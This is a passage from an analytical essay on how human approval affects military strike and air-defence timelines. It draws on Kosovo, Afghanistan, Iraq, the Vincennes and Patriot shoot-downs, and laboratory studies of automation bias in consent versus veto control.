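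The approval procedure makes an average of that order plausible. General Wesley Clark, the NATO commander, sent proposed targets to the White House, and they came back through the allies before planners could use them. *Time Sensitive Targeting* (Spedero, 2004), a paper by a US Navy officer at the Naval War College, describes the American review as more demanding than the allies' reviews. It covered each target's location and military value, the likely casualties, and the danger from a faulty weapon or an aircrew's mistake. Most of the other 18 NATO members needed only a general description of the type of target. British law also required British lawyers to approve any target for an aircraft based in the United Kingdom.

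A two-week wait for approval limits how many bridges are available to attack, even though a bridge can usually still be attacked after the wait. By Little's law, planners who wanted a hypothetical 20 newly approved targets a day would need about 280 under review at any time. NATO started the campaign with only 51 approved targets, and Clark had to hurry more through the system when the alliance decided to expand the bombing.

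Spedero, drawing on Clark's memoir, writes that the approval process gave Serbian forces in southern Serbia time to disperse, and that aircraft left many targets alone because the targets were no longer at the approved location. General Jumper, who commanded US air forces in Europe during the campaign, recalled turning aircraft around on their way to approved targets because a government had objected at the last minute.

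Target approval took longer in 1999 than in 1991, despite better communications, because more governments insisted on seeing each target. In 1991, a planning cell in Washington sent target descriptions to the Gulf, sometimes within minutes. Captains, majors and lieutenant colonels there worked them into the plan, and the air commander, Lieutenant General Charles Horner, gave final approval. The two-week average in 1999 can't show how many days the additional reviews added, because there is no comparable average for 1991.

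NATO handled mobile targets separately. Pilots over Kosovo often had to call the air operations centre for permission to attack vehicles they had found and identified themselves. The one-star generals who directed each shift there could also watch live video from Predator drones. A-10 pilots, who were hunting Serbian armour, complained that targets escaped while they waited. No source gives a typical waiting time, but aircraft had limited fuel, so a long wait could prevent an attack even if permission eventually came.

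### Nineteen minutes and three and a half hours

The best-known fast strike took place in Afghanistan in late 2001. Taliban troops and tanks had gathered on a ridge within sight of a US forward air controller, a specialist who directs aircraft from the ground. The controller measured their position with a laser range finder and sent the coordinates to the theatre command centre, which passed them to a B-52 bomber already in the air. The bomber struck 19 minutes later.

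A pre-authorisation let the controller release strikes on certain kinds of targets in that area, including tanks, so little or none of the 19 minutes was spent waiting for a senior commander. The target was also in plain view and close enough for the controller to identify with confidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine acknowledges that most strikes took much longer.

Spedero describes what seems to be the same strike, but in his version Northern Alliance fighters on horseback found a Taliban outpost, and the 19 minutes began when the air operations centre first heard of it. The 19 minutes would therefore exclude any time the fighters spent identifying the outpost and getting the message through. In both accounts, standing permission for the area made the speed possible.

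Strikes on other targets in the same war took hours. General Tommy Franks, who ran the campaign from Florida, admitted that US forces might have watched a Taliban convoy near Kandahar for three and a half hours before striking it, about 11 times as long as they took to strike the tanks on the ridge. Some of that time probably went on identifying the vehicles. Franks explained that his forces first had to establish whether they belonged to friends or enemies, because aid convoys used the same roads. Spedero also cites a *Washington Post* report of delays of up to four hours, which the newspaper linked to a complicated approval process.

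Under the guidance then in force, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld himself had to approve strikes on newly found targets such as vehicles that might be carrying senior Taliban or al-Qaeda leaders. The most famous target that US forces reportedly lost this way was Mullah Mohammad Omar, the Taliban leader. According to press accounts cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the vehicles around a compound where he was thought to be staying had left by the time approval came. In Seymour Hersh's version in *The New Yorker*, retold by Spedero, an armed Predator followed a convoy near Kabul, but headquarters refused permission to strike, mainly on a military lawyer's advice, and the convoy escaped.

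A faster approver might have saved the opportunity if approval came too late, but not if headquarters refused. Spedero warns that official accounts had not confirmed Hersh's story, so it is weak evidence for either version.

The approval rule also changed during the war. *Command and Control Considerations in Crisis Action Planning for Time Sensitive Targets* (Gill, 2004) reports that 12-man special forces teams could at first call for air strikes fairly freely. As more teams and regular troops arrived, commanders added a staff to select targets and keep strikes away from friendly forces. In many cases Franks kept approval authority for himself, which caused delays. The aircraft and weapons probably changed much less than the command structure did, so this example comes closer than most to isolating the effect of approval. But Gill gives no times, and the additional troops gave even a quick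 approver more people to avoid hitting.

### Jumper's ten minutes

In early 2002, Jumper, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said the kill chain could fall to 10 minutes or less. He measured it from when a sensor spots the target until a "shooter" locks on to it. This excluded any permission the crew still needed after locking on, as well as the weapon's release and flight. A year later, Air & Space Forces Magazine described the goal as striking the target in under 10 minutes, which is harder. The B-52's 19 minutes missed both goals, though by less on Jumper's measure.

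The Air Force hoped to save much of the time with data links. Major General Leaf, the Air Force's requirements chief, took part in two training flights soon after the Kosovo war. On one, he guided British Harrier pilots to a target by voice, from one landmark to the next, and they took about 10 minutes just to find it. On the other, F-16 pilots received the target's position and description over a simple data link and needed less than a minute to see it and attack. This was a small test, with different pilots and aircraft on each flight, but the saving is plausible because the link replaced a long verbal description.

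Nine minutes would be almost half of the B-52's time but only about 4% of the Kandahar convoy's, so the link is most valuable when approval is already quick. Leaf said the Air Force had to emphasise the approval process as much as the technical solution. He thought the time could fall to "near zero" if an aircraft was in position and the rules already allowed the attack.

Armed drones and live video removed other delays. In Afghanistan, AC-130 gunship crews who received Predator video on the way to a target could open fire on arrival instead of first making a couple of passes. Air Force officials said they could match a Predator image with coordinates in less than a minute. Neither improvement sped up decisions that had to come from Florida or Washington.

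### The 2003 targeting cell

For the invasion of Iraq, US Central Command tried to settle more approvals in advance. Gill describes how its planners sorted time-sensitive targets into categories and decided who could approve a strike in each. The air operations centre could approve some, others went to the commander of the air, land or other component, and the most sensitive went to the theatre commander or even the President. The planners also set aside a share of each day's flights for urgent targets and wrote procedures for diverting other flights to them.

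Aircrews and special forces also trained in Nevada to find and attack Scuds, and rehearsed the whole command arrangement there three or four times. Analysts divided Iraq into a grid and numbered every building in Baghdad, so that soldiers and pilots could identify a building to each other without describing it. US aircraft had already been patrolling large parts of the country for 12 years. The category rules were therefore only one of several reasons why strikes might have become faster.

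A time-sensitive targeting cell in Saudi Arabia received intelligence and sent coordinates to aircraft waiting over Iraq. Kometer (2007) writes in *Command in Air War* that the cell launched more than 50 rapid raids, some with as little as 15 minutes between intelligence tip and bomb release. Spedero, citing an Air Force summary, gives much larger totals of 156 time-sensitive targets and 686 other dynamic targets, which Newman and colleagues also cite. The difference may arise because a raid can include several targets, or because Kometer counted only the fastest responses. The time-sensitive label was also applied loosely. Many of the 22 missions Spedero flew in the war carried it, but he says many of the targets he received in the air did not meet the official criteria.

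Two other published times were longer than 15 minutes. On 7 April, a B-1B bomber hit a suspected leadership meeting 45 minutes after it was identified, and people presumed at the time that the bombs had missed Saddam Hussein by minutes. Staff Sergeant Brandy Hudson, an image analyst in Virginia, noticed an anti-aircraft missile system at an Iraqi airfield and called the cell. A fighter destroyed the system less than an hour after she spotted it. The system was not in pictures from five hours earlier, so it could have been there for several hours before the measured time began.

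None of these accounts gives a typical time for the cell's strikes or separates approval from the other steps. Spedero attributes the "unprecedented" speed to permissive rules, an effective command structure and faster intelligence. Gill also credits delegation. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither man compares approval times with those in Afghanistan, and the GAO audit found that the Department of Defense had no detailed measures of the improvement. The absence of Scud attacks in 2003 does not prove that the Scud preparations worked either, since Iraq may have had no Scuds left to fire.

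The reported times from all four wars do not share a clock:

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Reported time | Who approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, usual response to a Scud launch | Launch detected | Aircraft in the air | Several hours | Air commander's staff |
| Kosovo, fixed targets | Not stated | Approval | 14 days on average | White House and NATO allies |
| Afghanistan, tanks on a ridge | Controller measures range | Strike | 19 minutes | Controller, under advance authority |
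| Afghanistan, convoy near Kandahar | Surveillance begins | Strike | 3.5 hours | Not stated |
| Iraq 2003, missile system at an airfield | Analyst notices it | Target destroyed | Under an hour | Not stated |
| Iraq 2003, suspected leadership meeting | Identification | Bombs hit | 45 minutes | Not stated |
| Iraq 2003, fastest raids | Intelligence tip | Bombs released | 15 minutes | Not stated |

Only the Kosovo figure measures approval time alone, and it covers mostly fixed targets. The table gives no decision latency for mobile targets. The drop from 14 days to 15 minutes in the fourth column does not show progress, because the first figure describes a diplomatic procedure and the second describes the quickest bombing raids of a later war.

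### Why better links drew in senior commanders

US Air Force doctrine calls for "centralised control and decentralised execution", meaning that one commander directs the air campaign while people closer to the fighting carry out individual attacks. *Command in Air War* (Kometer, 2005), a doctoral dissertation that became a book, traces what happened to this principle as communications got faster over the four wars from 1991 to 2003.

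He argues first that, with no rival superpower in the 1990s, US political leaders often used detailed constraints to influence military operations directly. The more detailed these constraints became, the more closely the theatre commander held the authority to plan air strikes. A commander who has to answer to the White House for a strike on a particular building has good reason to review it personally.

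The air operations centre then took on a larger role because it could combine reports from many sensors into one picture, which lower levels could not yet do. Commanders were at first reluctant to interfere with missions in progress, but they found that some time-sensitive targets needed the centre's involvement. Kometer also points out that the technology that helps forces respond quickly lets senior decision-makers stay in the loop if they want to. For example, a video link to a headquarters speeds up the report of a target and also lets the general there take part in the decision.

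The difference between Kosovo and Afghanistan fits this explanation. In 1999, Predator video was scarce and did not leave the theatre, and even Clark did not receive it live. Permission for mobile targets stayed with the air operations centre. Two years later, a detailed picture of the battlefield reached Franks's headquarters in Florida, and he or his senior staff often decided whether to allow single strikes. *Reach-Forward* takes its title from the name some people gave this practice. Video was probably not the only cause, because the Afghan targets included individual Taliban and al-Qaeda leaders, whom politicians would have wanted to discuss in any case.

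Officers in Florida could see the target, but they knew less about the weather, the runways and the other missions that a delay would disrupt. Brigadier General Randall Gelwix, a shift director during the Kosovo campaign, said he could not simply hold a group of aircraft back for 90 minutes to wait for better weather, because the tankers that refuelled them came from England, four and a half hours away, and were already part of the next day's plan.

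Central approval also works only when there are few strikes. The Gulf War often had more than 1,000 aim points a day. At three minutes each, the average review time in the earlier queueing example, a single approver would need 50 hours to review 1,000 of them. Afghanistan involved far fewer forces, and the enemy had no sophisticated air defences, so Franks could supervise individual strikes without stalling the campaign.

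Delegating approval to the lowest possible level is not always quickest. A pilot who has to approve an attack must also identify the target and estimate the civilian harm, often with poorer information than the operations centre. Spedero therefore prefers an intermediate level, such as the time-sensitive targeting cell. Kometer found that commanders learned to delegate to speed up decisions, so better communications links did not move authority only upwards.

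He also describes cases in which the operations centre's approval had limited value. In 2003, some pilots with unused bombs asked ground troops on other radio frequencies whether they needed an attack, then called the centre for clearance. Staff there usually could not tell what the target was, so they could either refuse or trust the pilot and the controller on the ground. When they chose to trust them, their approval added almost no information.

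### Delegation against Islamic State

In the later war against Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, commanders delegated authority to approve strikes in stages, from the top commander to one-star generals and then to colonels. In Kosovo and Afghanistan, tighter control had accompanied improved technology. Because control loosened during the war against Islamic State, within one campaign and against one enemy, the change may be better evidence about approval than a comparison between wars.

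The sequence of delegations can provide that evidence only with approval times for similar targets from before and after each change. A rise in the number of strikes would be a poor substitute, because strike counts measure how many strikes were carried out, not how long approval took, and heavy fighting in a city such as Mosul produces more targets regardless of who approves them.

The change could still have shortened waits. A colonel close to the battle may already know where the friendly troops are and so need to make one or two fewer calls. Spreading requests over several approvers also shortens any queue. Both effects depend on the colonels having enough staff and information to make the same checks.

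### What commanders gained by waiting

Delay often had a reason. One commander in the campaign against Islamic State counted more than 100 cases in which the first identification of the enemy was wrong. Firing on the first report in those cases would have shortened engagement times, but it could have killed civilians or friendly fighters.

The count does not give an error rate, because that depends on how many identifications there were. A hundred mistakes would be 1% of 10,000 identifications but 20% of 500. The count also does not show who caught the mistakes. If analysts noticed them while watching the target, the time spent on surveillance prevented the errors, and a faster answer from the commander might not have let more through. If the commander asked for another look, the approval step prevented them.

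In Kosovo, Predator video showed a civilian farm tractor near a Serbian armoured personnel carrier, and the operations centre refused the strike. Spedero cites the case as a sign that the rules were too restrictive, though he accepts that the video prevented a violation of them. A commander who gave more weight to the people around the tractor could say the rules worked. The disagreement is about how much risk to civilians is acceptable, and timing the decision more precisely would not settle it.

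Allied approval in Kosovo also had a political purpose. The campaign depended on 19 governments, some of which would have to defend the bombing of a television transmitter in a crowded city to their own voters. Lieutenant General Michael Short, the air commander, called the 19-country process "counterproductive" and wanted political leaders to agree on the rules before the bombing began. That would have kept political control and removed most of the delay during the campaign. But governments may find it harder to agree in advance on every type of target than to object to a particular one, so his proposal could have reduced the number of targets or delayed the start.

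Striking too quickly and striking too slowly carry unequal risks. A strike on an aid convoy cannot be undone, while a convoy that escapes may appear again. Delay can still kill people if a Scud is launched before it can be hit. Patriot air-defence crews, who had far less time to decide, shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 war.

### Comparing one war with another

These campaigns differed too much for a comparison of their targeting times to isolate the effect of human approval. Satellite-guided JDAM bombs did not exist during the Gulf War. In 1999 only the B-2 could drop them, and by 2003 many types of aircraft could. The Serbian army hid tanks under trees, while in Afghanistan special forces or Afghan allies on the ground spotted many of the targets. In Iraq, US planners had months to prepare target lists and approval categories. The rules of engagement also changed in every war.

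The changes also affected one another. Precise bombs may make commanders willing to delegate, because they expect less damage around the target. Weak air defences let bombers circle overhead, which cuts the flight time and makes any wait for permission more noticeable. An analyst who compared only who gave permission in Kosovo and Iraq, or only the equipment, would attribute all of these effects to a single cause, either approval or technology.

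Comparing strikes within one war removes some of these differences. The two Afghan cases had the same theatre commander and broadly the same weapons. The pre-authorised strike took 19 minutes, while the convoy took three and a half hours. But in the pre-authorised case the controller could see tanks on a ridge, whereas the convoy was on a road that aid trucks also used. Even if the same controller had held authority over both, the convoy would probably have taken longer.

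## Air and missile defence

Air and missile defence is the clearest case of physics limiting human approval. An incoming missile's speed and distance determine how long a crew has to fire at it, and changing who approves the shot cannot extend that time. Delay in approving a strike on a launcher may mean losing the target, but delay in firing at an incoming missile may mean losing the ship or base the crew is defending.

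### Seconds left for a person

In an invented example, a ship's radar detects a missile at 25 km, and the crew must stop it before it comes within 5 km. The missile covers those 20 km in 67 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 22 seconds at 900. If tracking, launch and the interceptor's flight take 15 seconds, a person has about 52 seconds to decide about the slower missile and 7 about the faster one. In general:

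time for a person = (detection distance − stopping distance) / missile speed − time the equipment needs

The three-minute review in the earlier queueing example would outlast either missile's whole flight from detection to impact.

A more powerful radar may not help against a low-flying missile, because the Earth's curvature hides it. A radar 20 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 km away. A link to an aircraft that can see further gives earlier warning. Detecting the missile 10 km further out gives the person deciding 33 more seconds if it flies at about 300 metres per second, and 11 more if it flies at about 900.

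The crew may also want time for a second shot in case the first interceptor misses. If that takes another 10 seconds, 42 remain for a decision about the slower missile. The equipment alone would then need 25 seconds against the faster missile, but only 22 are available. If four of the slower missiles arrive together and one person considers them in turn, that person has 13 seconds for each, with no time set aside for a second shot.

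### Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx

Because these times are so short, designers let crews choose in advance how much the equipment may do without them. The exact settings are not public, but the broad modes are well known.

| System | What it does by itself | Where a person must approve | Where a person can only stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers | Detects and tracks many contacts, shares the data with other ships | Each launch, in the more manual settings | Launches at contacts that fit rules the crew entered earlier, in the most automatic setting |
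| Patriot, a ground-based missile system | Detects, tracks and classifies objects, ranks the threats | Each engagement, in semi-automatic mode | Engagements in automatic mode |
| Phalanx, a ship's radar-guided gun | Searches, tracks, aims and corrects its fire | Opening fire, in manual mode | Firing in automatic mode |

Phalanx is a ship's last defence and works over roughly the final 1.5 km, which a missile travelling at 300 metres a second crosses in 5 seconds. Approving each burst is hardly practical at that range, so the captain authorises fire in advance by switching on automatic mode. The captain has time to consider this decision but does not yet know what will appear on the radar.

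Patriot was one of the first US systems to bring "lethal autonomy" into combat, according to an Army human-factors researcher writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017). He uses the term for systems that can apply lethal force with little or no direct human oversight. MIT Technology Review reports that even in semi-automatic mode, the operator depends heavily on the computers, which display their conclusions as icons on a screen. The operator's approval of an engagement may therefore rest on the computers' conclusions.

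### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. The cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, so the case is about human approval under pressure rather than automatic firing.

Rogers had reasons to expect an attack. After missiles hit the frigate USS Stark the year before, commanders had told captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence staff had also warned of an unusual assault around the 4 July holiday. The Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats at 09:43, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from an airfield that Iran's military also used.

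The USS Vincennes detected the airliner almost at once. The decision to fire came 7 minutes and 5 seconds later, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Captain Rogers learned of a possible threat only about four minutes before he decided. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, said Rogers actually had less than one minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten miles.

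The crew made its most consequential identification early on, when an operator queried the aircraft's transponder and received a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The airliner was not transmitting that code. The operator had to move the range setting by hand to follow the contact, so the signal plausibly came from a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield. The code never appeared again, but the air-defence team kept treating the contact as an F-14.

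Rogers then asked for and received permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings. He held back because the ship had picked up no radar emissions to support the identification. For most of the remaining three minutes, he concentrated on the gunboats and a fouled gun and relied on an officer beside him for the air picture. The crew kept radioing warnings, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the only one that was clear enough came from another ship, the frigate USS Sides, 40 seconds before launch.

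Rogers was getting the airliner's correct altitude until 09:53:45, when it was about 15 nautical miles away. A petty officer then began reporting that it was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recordings show that it was climbing. The officer advising Rogers passed the report on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the climb immediately. At 09:54:05, 20 seconds after the last correct report, Rogers gave the order to fire. Two missiles hit the airliner eight nautical miles away and killed all 290 people on board, as *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655* recounts.

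The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Both judged that Rogers had acted correctly given what he knew.

If Crist was right, a glance at a display might have prevented the shoot-down, and 20 seconds was enough time for that. The Chairman's account implies instead that Rogers needed a better way to identify the aircraft than Aegis offered. The U.S. Department of Defense pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to recognise aircraft types. Either way, Rogers spent much of his limited time on the gunboats, and he might have spent a few more minutes on them too if he had had them.

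### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews defended troops and bases against ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On 22 March 2003, a US battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004).

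The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and noted that operators had learned to trust the software. Its public summary does not specify which mode each battery was using. In the Tornado case, at least, people made the decision to launch and had about one minute to make it, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

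The battery's radar screen showed a Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. They queried its transponder and got no answer, probably because the transponder had lost power without warning the pilot. The battery's software classified the jet as a missile because its descent fit very broad criteria, which were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide and not just those Iraq had.

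The crew had few ways to check whether an aircraft was friendly. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also had not loaded one of the two sets of transponder codes. British investigators called the crew's battery "autonomous", meaning that it was working largely cut off from headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The investigators thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft.

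They also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The one-minute limit applied only if the object was a missile. The crew couldn't know that it wasn't, and they had been trained to react quickly and engage early. US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), because the crew had followed the procedures and rules then in force.

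The Defense Science Board thought those procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but not this war. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the equipment mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so about 30% of all alarms would be false. With 900 incoming missiles and the same error rate, fewer than 0.5% would be. (The one-in-10,000 rate is invented. The actual record was two friendly aircraft among 11 targets, or 18%.)

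By July 2003, an Army briefing had recommended operating Patriot manually instead of automatically, avoiding "autonomous fire units" and marking out safe areas for friendly aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board later called for a protocol with more operator oversight and control, as well as new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the transponder system, which was already known to perform poorly in exercises. Manual firing alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew lacked the information to overrule what the screen showed.

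### The Red Sea and Kuwait

The US Navy reached similar conclusions about a more recent case. Late on 21 December 2024 GMT, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit its target after the crew had ejected, and the other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" for the cruiser's captain and poor cohesion across the group.

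The ship's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and had labelled the two jets "unknown", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The data link between the ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and the transponder system had been faulty for weeks. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reported that investigators found the captain's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" on the information he had. That verdict was much harsher than the one Rogers received in 1988.

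People could also have intervened after the first launch. A voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second. The delay still shows that on-the-loop control may achieve little, even with a plain warning, if the person who can stop the firing does not immediately realise what is happening.

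The largest recent friendly-fire case has no published explanation yet. On 2 March 2026 local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who blamed at least one Kuwaiti fighter. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that US Congressional Research Service figures also list the losses as friendly fire. Without a finding on who fired and how long they had to decide, the case provides no evidence about decision time. If a fighter pilot fired, it may also have little to do with the operating modes of ground batteries.

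### Too slow to keep, or too hurried to help

Human approval of each shot is too slow for some attacks. An operator with seven seconds to decide has time to press a button, but not to check a transponder and ask another unit what it sees. When several fast missiles arrive together, a force that requires separate approvals will probably let some through.

The shoot-downs only weakly support removing human approval more widely, because the crews that fired had about a minute or more to decide and fired too soon. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. Rogers's approval did not delay a necessary shot either. The day before Flight 655 was shot down, another US ship, USS Halsey, met a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 in the same waters and warned it away without firing.

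An attack on a defended base can succeed for reasons other than slow approval. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that radar never detected the Iranian drone that killed six US soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, so nobody had a target to approve.

These cases give more support to the opposite worry, that a hurried approval adds little protection. Rogers and the Patriot crew both accepted a wrong identification, and neither had independent evidence that corrected it. Automation bias may explain part of the Patriot crew's decision, though laboratory experiments can test that better than an accident inquiry can. It does not explain the false altitude reports on the Vincennes, because people passed on the wrong altitude even though the equipment showed the correct one.

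Investigators study approvals that failed. When an operator doubts that an icon on the display is a threat and holds fire, and the aircraft lands safely, there is usually no inquiry. Three bad decisions are therefore not enough to estimate how often human approval prevents a mistaken shoot-down. To estimate that, a navy or army would have to count the false alarms that crews rejected as well as those they acted on.

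The best policy probably depends on the ratio of incoming missiles to friendly or civilian aircraft nearby. In the 2003 example, a person who questioned every alarm would be right about three times in ten. With 900 missiles, the same person would be wrong more than 99% of the time, and each mistake could let a missile through. A captain can switch modes as conditions change, but has to recognise the change before the missiles arrive. The person approving a shot also needs a source of information besides the classification, such as a working transponder or a link to headquarters. Such a source failed in all three of the shoot-downs with published explanations.

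### Why ground targets are different

These results don't apply well to strikes on ground targets, where there is usually much more time to decide. An extra minute of checking would have taken all the time the crew had against the slower missile in the invented example, but it would have added less than 1% to the three and a half hours before the strike on the Kandahar convoy.

Fast missiles are also easier to identify than ground vehicles. Very few civilian objects fly towards a warship at 900 metres a second, so speed and direction alone rule out most mistakes. A truck carrying missiles, however, can look and move much like a truck carrying food. Software that works well against fast missiles may therefore be unreliable at identifying vehicles, and a commander has less reason to authorise attacks on a whole class of vehicles in advance.

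A ship's crew may die if they hold fire against an incoming missile, so the law and the rules of engagement give them wide latitude to defend themselves. In most ground strikes, waiting risks only the chance to strike. Those strikes also require an estimate of civilian harm that takes minutes, and a crew shooting at a missile over open sea rarely has to make one.

An approver at a busy headquarters may have no more time for each target than the Patriot crew had for the Tornado, but the headquarters commander can often increase that time by adding approvers.

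## Laboratory experiments with human operators

Accident inquiries rarely cover the alarms that crews correctly ignored. Experimenters can count such cases because they decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong, then record how many of the wrong ones participants reject. They can also give participants the same kind of target under different approval rules, which no air campaign does. However, the experimental task is simplified, and no lives are at risk.

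### Consent and veto

Researchers who study how people work with machines usually call in-the-loop control "management by consent" and on-the-loop control "management by exception". *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared both with manual control. Twelve people each searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. A decision aid gave one group advice that was always correct and the other group advice that was correct 95% of the time. The researchers did not tell either group how reliable the advice was.

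The aid was very simple by today's standards. It ran in a simulation, and the researchers built in its mistakes on purpose.

Performance was clearly better with consent than with manual control or the veto. The advantage over the veto is more surprising, because a system that waits for permission should be slower. A plausible reason is that consent makes the operator look at each recommendation when it arrives, while a veto relies on the operator to notice a bad one in time. But participants' ratings of their workload, awareness and trust also depended on how many drones they had and how good the advice was, so the experiment doesn't establish one best rule for every situation.

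The experiment was also small. Only one of the two groups received any wrong recommendations, and for that group only one in 20 was wrong, so there were few mistakes to catch. The researchers scored the efficiency of the whole mission, so the results do not show how long each consent took.

A later experiment at MIT had more mixed results. Each participant supervised four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit. The computer gave one of four levels of help, the highest of which was management by exception, where it acted unless the participant vetoed its decision. At this level, participants did best on several measures, but they also showed signs of automation bias, and their drones killed more friendly forces by mistake.

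The two experiments are compatible if a veto saves time when the machine is right but leads to deaths when it is wrong. This is probably the best interpretation, but the experiments used different tasks and neither repeated the other's comparison.

A veto doesn't remove waiting either. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) distinguished three reasons why a drone may have to wait for its operator. The operator may need time to remember what the drone was doing and then deal with it, other drones may be ahead of it in the queue, or the operator may not have noticed that it needs anything. The queueing formulas used for approvers cover the wait behind other drones and part of the time the operator needs for each drone, but not the delay before the operator notices.

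Cummings and Mitchell calculated how many drones one person could control, with and without the time drones spend waiting for the operator's attention. Including these waits reduced the number by up to 67%, which would lower an estimate of ten drones to between three and four. Most of the delay occurred because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. Even under management by exception, where there should be little queueing, the waits reduced the number by 36%, which would lower an estimate of ten to about six.

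These drone counts were calculated in a simulation, not observed with real crews. They suggest why the approval rule matters so much. If an operator takes 40 seconds to notice a recommendation, a weapon that requires consent waits for those 40 seconds, while one that fires unless vetoed within 30 seconds has already fired.

### When the advice is wrong

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied the quality of the advice instead. Eighteen participants did a "sensor to shooter" task, in which they chose an enemy target and the friendly unit that should attack it. They worked either without help or with one of four kinds of automation. One kind organised the relevant information, and the other three recommended a decision in different ways. The automation was right 80% of the time in one condition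 and 60% in the other. As in the 2002 study, the researchers had scripted its errors.

People decided faster with the automation than alone when it was right, but they were less accurate when it was wrong. Wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did in the 80% condition, and both kinds of help reduced it in the 60% condition.

The 80% result is more worrying for military use, because an armed force is unlikely to buy a tool that is wrong 40% of the time. A fairly good tool gives people a reason to stop looking at the underlying data, and without that data they can't catch its mistakes. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to give users organised information instead, or at least a way to inspect the raw data. Following that advice would probably lose some of the time that recommendations save.

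*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on how easily people change their minds after hearing a robot's opinion. Participants saw a rapid series of images of enemies and civilians, then had to say which of the two a particular image had shown and whether to kill the person. The robot then gave its opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The participants were students in the first experiment and people recruited online in the second.

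The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement carried no information about the right answer. Participants still reversed their decision most of the time when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference, and participants trusted a more human-like robot only slightly more.

Suppose that a person's first answer is right 70% of the time and that the person gives in to two-thirds of random objections. On the disputed images, the person keeps a right answer in 23% of cases and switches from a wrong one to a right one in 20%, which adds up to 43%. The same person would have done better without any adviser. (These rates are round numbers chosen for the example.)

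The experiment shows that high stakes, or at least a description of high stakes, don't by themselves make people stick to their decisions. It doesn't show that military approvers reverse most of their decisions whenever software disagrees. The images went by so quickly that participants had good reason to doubt their memory, whereas an analyst can usually replay the video and can learn over several weeks that an adviser is useless.

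*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) used a much larger sample of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after hearing from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most.

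If the same curve holds for officers, a half-day introduction to AI might leave them more willing to accept bad advice than they would be with no course. This is a guess, because the participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn also found that the difficulty of the task, people's confidence and the adviser's described competence affected how people responded to the advice, and officers would differ from the public on at least the first two.

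Both experiments measured whether people changed their answers, not how long approval takes. A person may give in to the machine after two seconds or after two minutes of worry, and the difference matters a great deal for engagement time.

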